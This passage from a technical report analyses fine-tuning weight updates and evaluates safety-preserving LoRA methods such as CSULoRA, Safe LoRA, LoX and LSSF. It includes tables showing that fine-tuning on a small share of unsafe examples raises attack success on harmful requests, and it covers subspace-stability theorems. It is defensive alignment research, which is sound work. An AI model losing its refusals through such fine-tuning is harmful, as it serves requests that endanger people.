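Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, avoid the identity problem by cutting off the weaker directions. They keep the smallest number of directions that holds 95 percent of the energy of $D$, on both the output side and the input side. This gives two projectors, $P_L$ and $P_R$, which split a LoRA update $X$ into four blocks:

| Block | Output directions | Input directions | Treatment |
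|---|---|---|---|
| $P_LXP_R$ | inside | inside | keep unchanged |
| $P_LX(I-P_R)$ | inside | outside | shrink |
| $(I-P_L)XP_R$ | outside | inside | shrink |
| $(I-P_L)X(I-P_R)$ | outside | outside | shrink |

The method multiplies each of the last three blocks by $1/(1+\lambda_b)$, where

$$\lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_{\text{inside}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here $E_b$, $E_{\text{inside}}$ and $E_{\text{total}}$ are the energies of the block, the first block and the whole update. The method shrinks a dominant block a lot and leaves blocks that are small relative to the first nearly intact. If the entire update lies in the last block, $\lambda_b$ is 20 and the method keeps about 5 percent of that block's length. A final SVD reduces the result to the original LoRA rank.

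To test the method, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests (attack success) and how well it followed instructions with precise constraints.

| | Llama-3.2-3B: attack success | Llama-3.2-3B: instructions | Gemma-3-4B: attack success | Gemma-3-4B: instructions |
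|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.69% | 73.57% | 2.50% | 76.50% |
| LoRA, no correction | 60.58% | 82.96% | 48.85% | 84.42% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.12% | 80.89% | 4.04% | 85.06% |
| CSULoRA | 1.73% | 79.20% | 1.35% | 85.78% |

CSULoRA did well on both models, but the Safe LoRA results may be more informative. With a threshold of 0.5 on both models, Safe LoRA almost completely restored refusals on Gemma but did not improve them on Llama. Safe LoRA corrects only the layers below the threshold, so it may not have corrected the important layers of Llama. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues inspected a threshold of 0.35, which some published Safe LoRA configurations use, and found that it affected very few layers and made a negligible difference.

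Each result comes from one training run with seed 42, so the table doesn't show how much the numbers would vary between runs. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a defended model three times on the same ten examples, which train it to obey every request, and attack success was 12, 38 and 77 percent. The effect of CSULoRA is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but the small differences between methods in the table are much less certain. Attack success in the table is also measured with a list of refusal phrases, so a harmless answer that contains none of them counts as a successful attack.

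Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe their subspace as only a proxy, which could be noisy, incomplete or mixed up with learning unrelated to safety. Even a working defence would not show that the subspace is specific to safety.

### Five ways of counting directions

Common rules for choosing $k$ can disagree by a factor of several hundred. Most rely on a measure of how many directions a matrix effectively uses. Altaf computed five such measures for an SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B and for the difference between two random initializations of the same model, which is pure noise. The table gives the averages as fractions of the maximum rank. The middle column shows each measure for a small matrix with singular values 3, 2 and 1 (this report's calculation).

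| Measure | Definition | For 3, 2, 1 | SFT update | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values of at least 1% of the largest | 3 | 0.973 | 0.996 |
| Effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to 1 | 2.75 | 0.816 | 0.928 |
| 90% energy rank | Fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 2 | 0.541 | 0.716 |
| Participation ratio | One divided by the sum of squared energy shares | 2 | 0.381 | 0.754 |
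| Stable rank | Energy divided by the largest squared singular value | 1.56 | 0.097 | 0.436 |

By threshold count, the fine-tuning update is almost indistinguishable from noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The update's top direction holds 4.2 percent of its energy, compared with 0.6 percent for noise, but most of the energy lies in a long tail of weak directions. Both results are correct because the threshold count mainly reflects the tail, while stable rank reflects the top. The threshold is also arbitrary. The update's count is 2 percent below that of noise when the threshold is 1 percent of the largest singular value, and 18 percent below when it is 10 percent.

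Without the noise column, readers could misread an energy rank of 0.541 as a sign of a diffuse update and a stable rank of 0.097 as a sign of a very concentrated one. Even noise has a stable rank well below 1, about a quarter of the maximum for a square random matrix. Choosing how many directions to keep also requires a threshold for individual singular values, which the noise column doesn't provide.

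### From a measure to a cutoff

Perin and colleagues chose $k$ by testing how many directions the model needed to keep refusing harmful requests. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on data about helpfulness and harmlessness, then kept only the top $k$ directions of each matrix's difference. Six directions were enough for the model trained on the most data, and three were enough for the others. They warn that this result is not deterministic because another language model judged the answers. The best $k$ for their defence also depended on the attack. Six directions gave the lowest attack success after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, but 100 worked much better than six against training for total obedience.

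Ponkshe and colleagues instead keep a fixed fraction of the maximum rank and repeat their tests with fractions from 0.01 to 0.99. This avoids dependence on one cutoff, but each fraction is applied equally to matrices whose difference is concentrated in a few directions and those whose difference is spread across many.

Some methods use entropy to choose the cutoff, which tends to keep many directions. Timber, an editing method that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the effective rank of the difference as its cutoff and scales down the directions beyond it. On Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf found that this cutoff keeps 83 percent of the directions and 98.9 percent of the energy. In Altaf's tests, the edit had no measurable effect on school mathematics problems or on a set of graduate-level science questions. A cutoff at the stable rank left only 41 percent of the energy untouched, so it changed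 the model more. But on the mathematics problems, scaling the whole update down to the same size improved accuracy by 3.4 points, more than either cutoff did.

*LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also uses an entropy rule, but it decomposes a matrix of layer outputs instead of $D$. The method runs 128 harmful requests with refusals through the aligned model, records each layer's outputs, and uses their top singular vectors to define the subspace. It then projects the weight difference onto that subspace. Its $k$ therefore reflects how varied the layer's outputs are on those 128 examples and is a poor guide to the spectrum of $D$.

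### What a 95 percent energy rule keeps

The energy rule in CSULoRA keeps 95 percent of the energy, which requires keeping most of the directions because the singular values have a long tail. In Altaf's SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, capturing 90 percent of the energy requires 54 percent of the directions. Because singular values are sorted in decreasing order, capturing 95 percent must require between 57 and 77 percent of the directions. The same reasoning gives 46 to 72 percent for SmolLM2-360M.

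Perin and colleagues' measurements on Llama-2-7B provide an independent check. They report the share of the norm in the top $k$ directions, which one has to square to get energy. The top 10 directions hold about 15 to 22 percent of the energy and the top 2,000 of 4,096 hold about 93 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take between 51 and 64 percent of the directions. That is more than 2,000, compared with the three to six that restored refusals in the same models. (These ranges are this report's calculations and treat averages over matrices as if they described one matrix.)

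A subspace this large overlaps with almost anything. Suppose it contains 60 percent of the directions of an 896 by 896 matrix, or 538. Projecting an unrelated update onto it keeps 60 percent of that update's energy on average, and two random subspaces of this size have an overlap of 0.60. Any two 538-dimensional subspaces of an 896-dimensional space must share at least 180 dimensions, so their overlap can never fall below 0.33. An overlap of 0.6 between the subspaces of two runs is therefore no evidence of agreement at this size, although it would be strong agreement at $k = 16$.

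Ponkshe and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour in real models. As they enlarged their subspace, the share of a later update's energy inside it grew linearly, for useful and harmful updates alike. Random subspaces gave the same pattern. One of their measures also sets the size of each subspace by its share of the energy, so they compare its overlaps with a random baseline that rises with that size.

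By the same arithmetic, if both of CSULoRA's subspaces contain 60 percent of the directions and a LoRA update's energy is spread evenly across all directions, 36 percent of that energy lies in the first block. The shrinkage formula then reduces the update to about 80 percent of its length, and the result has a cosine of 0.98 with the original (this report's calculation, before the final reduction in rank). It would be surprising if such a mild correction cut attack success from 60.58 to 1.73 percent. Perhaps the harmful updates lie mostly outside the subspaces. The subspaces may also be much smaller than the rule implies, since the method approximates them with a randomized algorithm and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues don't report the resulting $k$. Reporting $k$ and comparing the method with uniform shrinkage to the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

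### The same spectrum without alignment

Even a well-chosen cutoff describes only the shape of the spectrum. Altaf used matched controls to test whether alignment training leaves a recognizable shape. Both small models received the same number of training tokens from instructions, Wikipedia, Python code, or Wikipedia articles with each article's words shuffled. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the comparison also includes the DPO run and its half-swapped control.

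| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B: 90% energy rank | Qwen2.5-0.5B: stable rank | SmolLM2-360M: stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.541 | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.531 | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.543 | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Shuffled words | 0.440 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Real preferences | 0.536 | 0.053 | – |
| Half-swapped preferences | 0.537 | 0.055 | – |
| Noise | 0.716 | 0.436 | 0.354 |

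Instruction data doesn't produce an unusual stable rank in either model. On SmolLM2-360M, the stable rank varies much more between types of data than between seeds, but the value for instructions falls between those for Wikipedia and code. The runs are not perfectly matched, because the instruction runs trained only on the answers while the others trained on every word, and the code runs took fewer optimizer steps. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, the stable rank of the code update rose to 0.114 on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.042 on SmolLM2-360M, which moved it further from that of the instruction runs.

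The preference runs are the closest match to alignment training. The model trained on real preferences chose the better of two new answers 65 percent of the time, and the model trained with half the labels swapped did so 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. But an energy rule would keep the same number of directions for both. This comparison covers one small model and fairly weak preference learning, so the effect of stronger training might be easier to see in the weights.

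Training on shuffled words, which teach little beyond how often each word occurs, produced the most concentrated update. A single direction held 9 percent of the update's energy on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 21 percent on SmolLM2-360M. Altaf suspected that this direction makes frequent words more likely, but the top directions of the instruction and code updates also do this in late layers, so the concentration remains unexplained.

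Released models show no consistent pattern either. At 0.5 billion parameters, the coding version of Qwen2.5 has a more concentrated update than the instruction-tuned version (stable rank 0.194 versus 0.280). At 1.5 billion parameters, the order reverses (0.191 for coding versus 0.051 for instruction tuning). These models also differ greatly in how much training they received, and rounding affects the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model.

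## Bounding how far the subspace can rotate

The run-specific variation $N$ generally rotates the top-$k$ subspace of $D = S + N$ away from the top-$k$ subspace of the common update $S$. Davis and Kahan (1970) and Wedin (1972) proved upper bounds on the angle between the two subspaces. Both bounds divide the size of $N$ by the gap at the cut. Size here usually means the operator norm $\lVert N\rVert$, the largest singular value of $N$, which is the most that $N$ can stretch a vector of length one.

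### Why the noise is divided by the gap

The argument is simplest for symmetric matrices, which stretch each of their eigenvectors by a factor, the eigenvalue, without turning it. Let $u$ be one of the top $k$ eigenvectors of $S$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and let $w$ be an eigenvector of $D$ that falls below the cut, with eigenvalue $\mu$. If the noise had not moved the subspace, $u$ and $w$ would be perpendicular and $w^\top u$ would be zero. Since $N = D - S$,

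$$w^\top N u = w^\top D u - w^\top S u = (\mu - \lambda)\, w^\top u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w^\top u = \frac{w^\top N u}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

The component of $u$ in $w$ equals the noise coupling the two directions divided by the difference in their strengths, so a little noise is enough to mix two directions of nearly equal strength.

The Davis-Kahan theorem combines these leaks into one limit. Let $U_k$ hold the top $k$ eigenvectors of $S$ as columns, let $\theta_{\max}$ be the largest principal angle between the two top-$k$ subspaces, and let $\Delta = \lambda_k(S) - \lambda_{k+1}(D)$ be the distance from the weakest kept eigenvalue of $S$ to the strongest discarded eigenvalue of $D$. If $\Delta$ is positive, then

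$$\sin\theta_{\max} \le \frac{\lVert N U_k\rVert}{\Delta} \le \frac{\lVert N\rVert}{\Delta}.$$

The first numerator measures only the noise's effect on the kept directions. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) notes that the theorem holds whether the directions below the cut are noise or weaker parts of the signal.

### Wedin's theorem for weight matrices

Checkpoint differences are not symmetric and often not square, so they need Wedin's version. Let $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_{k+1}$ be singular values of $S$, and let $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold its top $k$ left and right singular vectors. In the form that Chen and colleagues prove, if $\lVert N\rVert$ is smaller than the gap $\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}$, then

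$$\sin\theta_{\max} \le \frac{\max\{\lVert N^\top U_k\rVert, \lVert N V_k\rVert\}}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1} - \lVert N\rVert} \le \frac{\lVert N\rVert}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1} - \lVert N\rVert}.$$

The same bound holds for both the output and input subspaces. We subtract $\lVert N\rVert$ in the denominator because the noise can raise the largest discarded singular value by that much, which narrows the gap.

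Suppose $S$ has singular values 10, 8, 3 and 2.8 and no others, and the noise has operator norm 1.

| Cut | Gap | Bound on the sine | Largest possible angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 2 | 1/(2 − 1) = 1 | no guarantee |
| $k=2$ | 5 | 1/(5 − 1) = 0.25 | 14.5° |
| $k=3$ | 0.2 | does not apply | no guarantee |
| $k=4$ | 2.8 | 1/(2.8 − 1) = 0.56 | 34° |

At $k=2$ every principal angle is at most 14.5 degrees, so the overlap is at least $1 - 0.25^2$, or about 0.94. At $k=3$ the cut falls between two directions of almost the same strength, and there is no guarantee which of them the subspace of $D$ contains. Adding the fourth direction restores a guarantee, even though that direction is the weakest. When two directions are nearly tied, keeping both or neither is therefore safer than keeping one.

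### Near ties that do rotate

The missing guarantee at a near tie is not just a weakness of the proof. Take

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top eigenvector of $S$ is the first axis. For a symmetric two-by-two matrix, the top eigenvector makes an angle $\theta$ with that axis, where $\tan 2\theta$ is twice the off-diagonal entry divided by the difference of the diagonal entries. For $D$ this is $0.2/0.2 = 1$, so noise with less than a tenth of the strength of the signal has rotated the top eigenvector by 22.5 degrees.

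Even tiny noise can rotate the subspace a lot if the gap between eigenvalues is also tiny. Chen and colleagues give an example, which they credit to Hsu, where $S = \mathrm{diag}(1+\epsilon, 1-\epsilon)$ and the noise changes it to a matrix with ones on the diagonal and $\epsilon$ elsewhere. The top eigenvector rotates by 45 degrees however small $\epsilon$ is.

The subspace can also rotate a full 90 degrees. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give an example whose smallest case has $S = \mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and $D = \mathrm{diag}(2-\epsilon, 2)$. The noise norm is only slightly larger than half the gap, but the noise makes the second axis the stronger one, so the old and new top directions are perpendicular. Once the noise norm exceeds half the gap, no theorem that uses only these two quantities can rule out a 90-degree rotation.

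### Which gap and which constant

Published versions of these theorems have different constants, partly because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues use a factor of $\sqrt2$ because they bound the distance between two sets of basis vectors after the best rotation, which can be up to $\sqrt2$ times the sine. The constant for the sine itself is 1. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem Under a Moderate Gap Condition*, state the theorem with $\pi/2$, the best constant when kept and discarded eigenvalues may alternate along the number line. They calculate that guaranteeing an error of 0.01 requires a gap of about 157 times the noise. For a top-$k$ cut, all the kept eigenvalues lie on one side of the discarded ones, so the constant is 1 and a gap of 100 times the noise is enough.

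The gap can also come from $S$ alone or combine values from $S$ and $D$, as $\Delta$ does, and the choice matters in the near-tie example. The gap in $S$ is 0.2, so Wedin's bound is $0.1/(0.2-0.1) = 1$, which doesn't restrict the angle because a sine never exceeds 1. The second eigenvalue of $D$ is 0.959, so $\Delta$ is 0.241 and the Davis-Kahan bound is 0.414, or 24.5 degrees. The true angle is 22.5 degrees.

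Yu and colleagues wanted a bound that needs no assumption about the spectrum of $D$. For symmetric matrices they get

$$\sqrt{\sin^2\theta_1 + \dots + \sin^2\theta_k} \;\le\; \frac{2\min\{\sqrt{k}\,\lVert N\rVert,\ \lVert N\rVert_F\}}{\lambda_k(S) - \lambda_{k+1}(S)}.$$

Their version for singular vectors replaces the denominator with $\sigma_k^2 - \sigma_{k+1}^2$ and multiplies the numerator by $2\sigma_1 + \lVert N\rVert$. The resulting bound can be much weaker than Wedin's. In the example with singular values 10, 8, 3 and 2.8, it guarantees an overlap of 0.42 at $k=2$, compared with 0.94 from Wedin (this report's calculation).

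For most uses, a simpler bound is enough: the sine is at most $2\lVert N\rVert$ divided by the gap. This follows from Wedin's bound, which is no larger than the simpler one whenever the simpler one is below 1. If $S$ has rank exactly $k$, the gap is $\sigma_k$ and the bound becomes $2\lVert N\rVert/\sigma_k$, the form in *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026).

Someone with a checkpoint difference knows the singular values of $D$ but not those of $S$. Fortunately the theorem works in both directions, since $S$ is also $D$ plus the perturbation $-N$. In this report's adaptation,

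$$\sin\theta_{\max} \le \frac{\lVert N\rVert}{\sigma_k(D) - \sigma_{k+1}(D) - \lVert N\rVert},$$

where the only unknown is $\lVert N\rVert$. The bound is below 1 only if the gap in $D$ is more than twice the noise norm, and in that case $S$ must have a gap at $k$ as well. The earlier example of a misleading gap, $D = \mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ with $S = \mathrm{diag}(2,2)$, sits exactly at the limit, with a gap of 2 and a noise norm of 1.

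### When the noise is unrelated to the signal

The classical theorems allow for the worst possible noise, which acts only to mix the two directions on either side of the cut. Random noise is rarely like this. How much directions $k$ and $k+1$ of $S$ mix depends mostly on numbers like $u_{k+1}^\top N v_k$. If $N$ is an 896 by 896 matrix whose entries are independent with standard deviation $\tau$, such a number is typically about $\tau$, while the operator norm is about $60\tau$ (this report's calculation). The rest of the noise mostly pushes direction $k$ towards directions where $S$ has singular value zero. Those are separated from direction $k$ by $\sigma_k$, which can be much larger than the gap.

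Wang (2024), in *Analysis of Singular Subspaces Under Random Perturbations*, makes this precise for a signal of rank $r$ in Gaussian noise. If the gap is large enough compared with $\tau$ and $r$, then with high probability, and up to a constant factor,

$$\sin\theta_{\max} \lesssim \frac{\tau\sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{r + \log(m+n)}}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}} + \frac{\lVert N\rVert}{\sigma_k}.$$

The first term disappears if $k = r$. Only a small part of the noise is now divided by the gap.

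The constant factor is too large to ignore, though. In Wang's version with explicit numbers, a rank-four signal in an 896 by 896 matrix needs a gap of more than 450 times the noise norm before the theorem applies (this report's calculation). With a gap that large, Wedin's theorem already limits the sine of the angle to about 0.002. Wang did not try to optimise these constants. The result describes how the angle scales in very large matrices and isn't suited to calculating a bound for a small language model.

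Wang's version for general noise has more usable constants and does not require Gaussian entries. Let $L$ be the operator norm of the part of the noise that connects the signal's own input directions to its own output directions. If the gap is at least $2L$ and $k$ is smaller than $r$,

$$\sin\theta_{\max} \le 2\sqrt{k}\left(\frac{L}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}} + \frac{2\lVert N\rVert^2}{(\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1})\,\sigma_k}\right) + \frac{2\lVert N\rVert}{\sigma_k}.$$

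Suppose $S$ has singular values 100 and 99.5, the noise norm is 1 and $L$ is 0.05, about the value Gaussian noise would give in an 896 by 896 matrix. At $k=1$ Wedin's theorem doesn't apply, because the gap is only half the noise norm. Wang's bound is 0.30, or about 17 degrees (this report's calculation). However, Wang's bound isn't useful for the cut between singular values 3 and 2.8, where the signal is only three times as strong as the noise.

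The product of gap and signal strength is 50 in the first of these cases and 0.6 in the second, with a noise norm of 1 in both. Bhardwaj and Vu (2023), in *Matrix Perturbation*, restate an earlier theorem by O'Rourke, Vu and Wang that requires this product to be large compared with $\lVert N\rVert^2$. In one of their examples, the signal has low rank and entries of about the same size as the noise. The gap then needs to be only of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ for an $n$ by $n$ matrix, while the classical theorem requires order $\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 896$, those are 2.6 and 30, before constants.

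Tran and Vu drop the assumption that the noise is random. They need a gap of at least four times the noise norm but no more than a quarter of $\sigma_k$. For rectangular matrices,

$$\sin\theta_{\max} \le 24\sqrt2\left(\frac{\lVert N\rVert}{\sigma_k}\log\frac{6\sigma_1}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}} + \frac{r^2 x}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the number of directions whose strength is at least about half of $\sigma_k$, and $x$ is the largest value of $|u_i^\top N v_j|$ among them. If the noise is not aligned with the signal, $x$ is much smaller than $\lVert N\rVert$. Wedin's theorem gives a bound of 1/3 when the gap is four times the noise norm. Even with $x = 0$, the new bound improves on 1/3 only if $\sigma_k$ is more than about 700 times the noise norm (this report's calculation). The new bound is therefore useful mainly for showing how the rotation bound depends on these quantities.

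In fine-tuning, $N$ may also be related to $S$. Updates from unrelated datasets share output directions much more than expected by chance, so the run-specific part may be concentrated in the same directions as the common part. Three runs would allow a direct check, which compares $u_i^\top(D_2 - D_3)v_j$ with the operator norm of $D_2 - D_3$, where $u_i$ and $v_j$ are singular vectors from the first run. For independent noise in an 896 by 896 matrix the ratio should be about 1/60, and a much larger value would mean that the noise is disproportionately large in the signal's directions. The variance of the noise may also differ between entries, a case that *Geometric bias in eigenspace perturbation under random heterogeneous noise* (2026) treats for eigenspaces.

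### Separate bounds for inputs and outputs

Wedin's theorem gives one limit for both sides of the matrix, so it has to cover the worse of the two. Cai and Zhang (2016), in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics*, separate them by looking at where the noise acts. Let $z_{\text{out}}$ be the operator norm of the part of $N$ that sends kept input directions to discarded output directions, and $z_{\text{in}}$ that of the part that sends discarded inputs to kept outputs. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest singular value of $U_k^\top D V_k$, the block of $D$ that connects the kept directions of $S$, and let $\beta$ be the largest singular value of the block that connects the discarded ones. Then for the output side

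$$\sin\theta_{\max} \le \frac{\alpha z_{\text{out}} + \beta z_{\text{in}}}{\alpha^2 - \beta^2 - \min(z_{\text{out}}, z_{\text{in}})^2},$$

provided the denominator is positive. Exchanging $z_{\text{out}}$ and $z_{\text{in}}$ gives the bound for the input side.

For example, take $S = 3u_1v_1^\top$ and $N = 2u_1v_2^\top$. The noise changes which inputs the update responds to but adds output only along $u_1$, so $z_{\text{out}} = 0$, $z_{\text{in}} = 2$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 0$. The output-side bound is zero, and the output direction does not move. The input-side bound is 0.67, and the true sine is 0.55. Wedin's theorem gives $2/(3-2) = 2$ for both sides, which is no restriction because a sine cannot exceed 1.

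The LoRA runs with different seeds in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* resemble this example because their top output directions matched, but their top input directions hardly matched at all. A single bound for both sides would have to be loose enough to cover the input side, so it would not show how stable the output side is.

The shape of the matrix matters even if the noise affects both sides equally. For independent noise, Cai and Zhang show that the subspace on the side with more dimensions is harder to estimate. In the 128 by 896 matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the squared error should be roughly seven times larger on the input side if the signal is strong (this report's calculation, ignoring constants). In the 4,864 by 896 feed-forward matrices, the output side is harder. For very elongated matrices, there is a range of signal strengths where the SVD finds the subspace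 on the short side but no method can find the one on the long side.

### How large the noise is in fine-tuning

Applying any of these bounds requires an estimate of $N$, and the signed cosine between two runs provides a first one. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ have the same Frobenius norm $\lVert D\rVert_F$ and signed cosine $c$, then

$$\lVert D_1 - D_2\rVert_F^2 = \lVert D_1\rVert_F^2 + \lVert D_2\rVert_F^2 - 2\langle D_1, D_2\rangle = 2(1-c)\,\lVert D\rVert_F^2.$$

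When Altaf repeated supervised fine-tuning, the two updates were the same size to within about 1 percent on both models. The cosine between them was 0.189 on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.420 on SmolLM2-360M, so the distance between the runs was 1.27 and 1.08 times the size of an update, respectively. On both models, the runs were further from each other than from the base model. Since $D_1 - D_2 = N_1 - N_2$ contains the variation of two runs, the size of $N$ in one run is smaller than this distance by a factor of $\sqrt2$, or about 0.90 and 0.76 times the size of the update.

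With these numbers, a bound based on the Frobenius norm can't give any information. That version of Wedin's theorem limits $\sqrt{\sin^2\theta_1 + \dots + \sin^2\theta_k}$ to $\lVert D_1 - D_2\rVert_F$ divided by the gap, but the left side can never exceed $\sqrt{k}$. Each of the top $k$ directions has a strength of at least $\sigma_k$, so $k\sigma_k^2$ is at most the total energy, $\lVert D\rVert_F^2$. The gap is at most $\sigma_k$, and therefore at most $\lVert D\rVert_F/\sqrt{k}$. This makes the bound at least $1.27\sqrt{k}$ on Qwen2.5-0.5B and $1.08\sqrt{k}$ on SmolLM2-360M, for every $k$ and every spectrum. By this report's derivation, the bound is also uninformative for any two equally large runs with a cosine of 0.5 or less.

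The Frobenius norm combines the noise in all directions, including hundreds that barely affect the top of the spectrum, while the operator norm measures only the noise in the strongest direction. Yu and colleagues note that the operator norm can be much smaller than the Frobenius norm for a large matrix. For independent noise in an 896 by 896 matrix, it is about one fifteenth as large.

Its size for real fine-tuning noise depends on how concentrated $N$ is. The table covers a favourable case, where $N$ is as spread out as Gaussian noise, and a case where $N$ is as concentrated as the update itself. The last three rows are relative to $\sigma_1$, the largest singular value of $D$. Everything below the first row is this report's calculation from Altaf's cosines and stable ranks, treating averages over matrices as if they described one matrix.

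| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Signed cosine between two runs | 0.189 | 0.420 |
| $\lVert D_1 - D_2\rVert_F$ relative to $\lVert D\rVert_F$ | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| $\lVert N\rVert_F$ relative to $\lVert D\rVert_F$ | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| $\lVert N\rVert$ if $N$ is like Gaussian noise | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| $\lVert N\rVert$ if $N$ is as concentrated as $D$ | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Gap after the first direction | 0.14 | 0.25 |

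Wedin's theorem gives a useful bound only if the gap between consecutive singular values of $D$ is more than twice the noise norm. In the favourable case, the gap must exceed 0.85 on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.40 on SmolLM2-360M, and the gap after the first direction is well below the threshold on both models. Later gaps are unlikely to be large enough, because the singular values decline slowly. In the unfavourable case, the gap would have to exceed $\sigma_1$, which is impossible because $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. Individual matrices may have larger gaps than the average, but for a typical matrix the theorem gives no guarantee, however many directions the subspace includes.

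With the weights of two runs, one can replace these guesses with a measurement. The steps are short:

1. Subtract the two updates, matrix by matrix, to get $D_1 - D_2 = N_1 - N_2$.
2. Compute the largest singular value $s$ of the result.
3. Use $s$ as a cautious estimate of $\lVert N\rVert$, or $s/\sqrt2$ if the noise looks Gaussian.

For independent runs, the average of $s$ lies between one and two times the average of $\lVert N\rVert$. The upper limit follows from the triangle inequality. The lower limit holds because $N_2$ averages to zero, so subtracting it cannot reduce the norm on average. Dividing $s$ by $\sqrt2$ estimates $\lVert N\rVert$ correctly for Gaussian noise, but gives too low a value if each run's noise is concentrated in a different direction. The subtraction cancels any variation that both runs share, so $s$ does not include it.

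Someone with two runs should also measure the principal angles between the two estimated subspaces directly. The bound adds a limit on the angle between an estimate and the unobserved subspace $S$. It can also help with a released model with only one run, if a smaller replication gives a plausible value for the noise relative to the update.

### What a bound above one means

Every sine is at most 1, so a bound of 1 or more rules out no rotation, but it isn't evidence that the subspace is unstable. For example, if $S = \mathrm{diag}(10, 9)$ and $N = \mathrm{diag}(1, -1)$, the noise norm equals the gap and Wedin's theorem gives no guarantee. But $D = \mathrm{diag}(11, 8)$ has the same top direction as $S$, because this noise changes only the strengths.

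Real updates can also have similar output subspaces when the Frobenius bound is vacuous. At the lowest learning rate, the signed cosine between the LoRA runs with different seeds implies that updates of equal size would differ by 1.36 times that size, but the runs' top output directions were only about 8 degrees apart. The bound is also vacuous for Altaf's two DPO runs, whose output subspaces still overlapped well above chance.

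When a gap closes during training, the Davis-Kahan bound diverges. This shows only that the theorem no longer rules out a rotation of the dominant subspace, but it is easy to mistake for evidence of one. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* applies the theorem to a moving window of training updates and links the diverging bound to such a rotation. The paper also reports observing these rotations, and the evidence for them comes from those observations rather than from the bound.

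## Testing which directions stand out from random noise

Wedin's theorem bounds the angle for the worst possible noise. If the noise entries are random and independent, we can calculate the angle itself. The same calculation shows which singular values of $D$ are too large to be noise.

### A few directions in a matrix of noise

The usual setting for this calculation is the spiked model, which writes the checkpoint difference as

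$$D = S + N, \qquad S = t_1 a_1 b_1^\top + \dots + t_r a_r b_r^\top.$$

Here the common update $S$ is a sum of a few spikes, each with a strength $t_i$, an output direction $a_i$ and an input direction $b_i$. The entries of $N$ are independent, with mean zero and the same standard deviation $\tau$. Real fine-tuning noise may not look like this, so we check this in the next section.

The singular values of a large matrix of pure noise fill a continuous range called the bulk. For an $n$ by $n$ matrix, the bulk runs from 0 to $2\tau\sqrt n$, the bulk edge. Dividing $D$ by the noise unit $\tau\sqrt n$ puts the edge at 2. For an 896 by 896 matrix, this unit is about $30\tau$.

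Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016), in *Cleaning large Correlation Matrices*, trace the theory of the bulk to Marčenko and Pastur in 1967 and the spiked model to Johnstone in 2001. They also report that correlation matrices of stock returns roughly fit the spiked model, since most eigenvalues look like pure noise and a handful lie well outside the bulk.

### When a spike leaves the bulk

A weak spike does not visibly change the spectrum. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered in 2005 that a spike becomes visible abruptly as it gets stronger. This abrupt change is called the BBP transition, after their initials. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2012) worked out the transition for singular values and singular vectors in *The Singular Values and Vectors of Low Rank Perturbations*.

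The argument for one spike in a square matrix is short. Let $y$ be the largest singular value of $D$, with singular vectors $\hat u$ and $\hat v$, so that

$$(N + t\,ab^\top)\hat v = y\,\hat u, \qquad (N + t\,ab^\top)^\top \hat u = y\,\hat v.$$

One can solve these equations for $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ and ask how much of each lies along the true directions. If $a$ and $b$ have nothing to do with the noise, the answer in a large matrix is

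$$a^\top\hat u = t\,\varphi(y)\; b^\top\hat v, \qquad b^\top\hat v = t\,\varphi(y)\; a^\top\hat u, \qquad \varphi(y) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{y}{y^2 - z_i^2},$$

where the $z_i$ are the singular values of the noise alone. Substituting one equation into the other shows that either both products are zero or $\varphi(y) = 1/t$. Above the bulk edge, $\varphi$ falls as $y$ grows, and its largest value is 1, at the edge itself. A solution outside the bulk therefore exists only if $t$ is greater than 1. This is the detection threshold. Above it, the spike appears at

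$$y = t + \frac1t,$$

and the squared cosine between the estimated and true direction is $1 - 1/t^2$, on both the input and the output side. The sine of the angle is then simply $1/t$.

| Strength $t$ | Largest singular value of $D$ | Squared cosine with the truth | Angle | Squared cosine between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.00 (bulk edge) | 0 | 90° | 0 |
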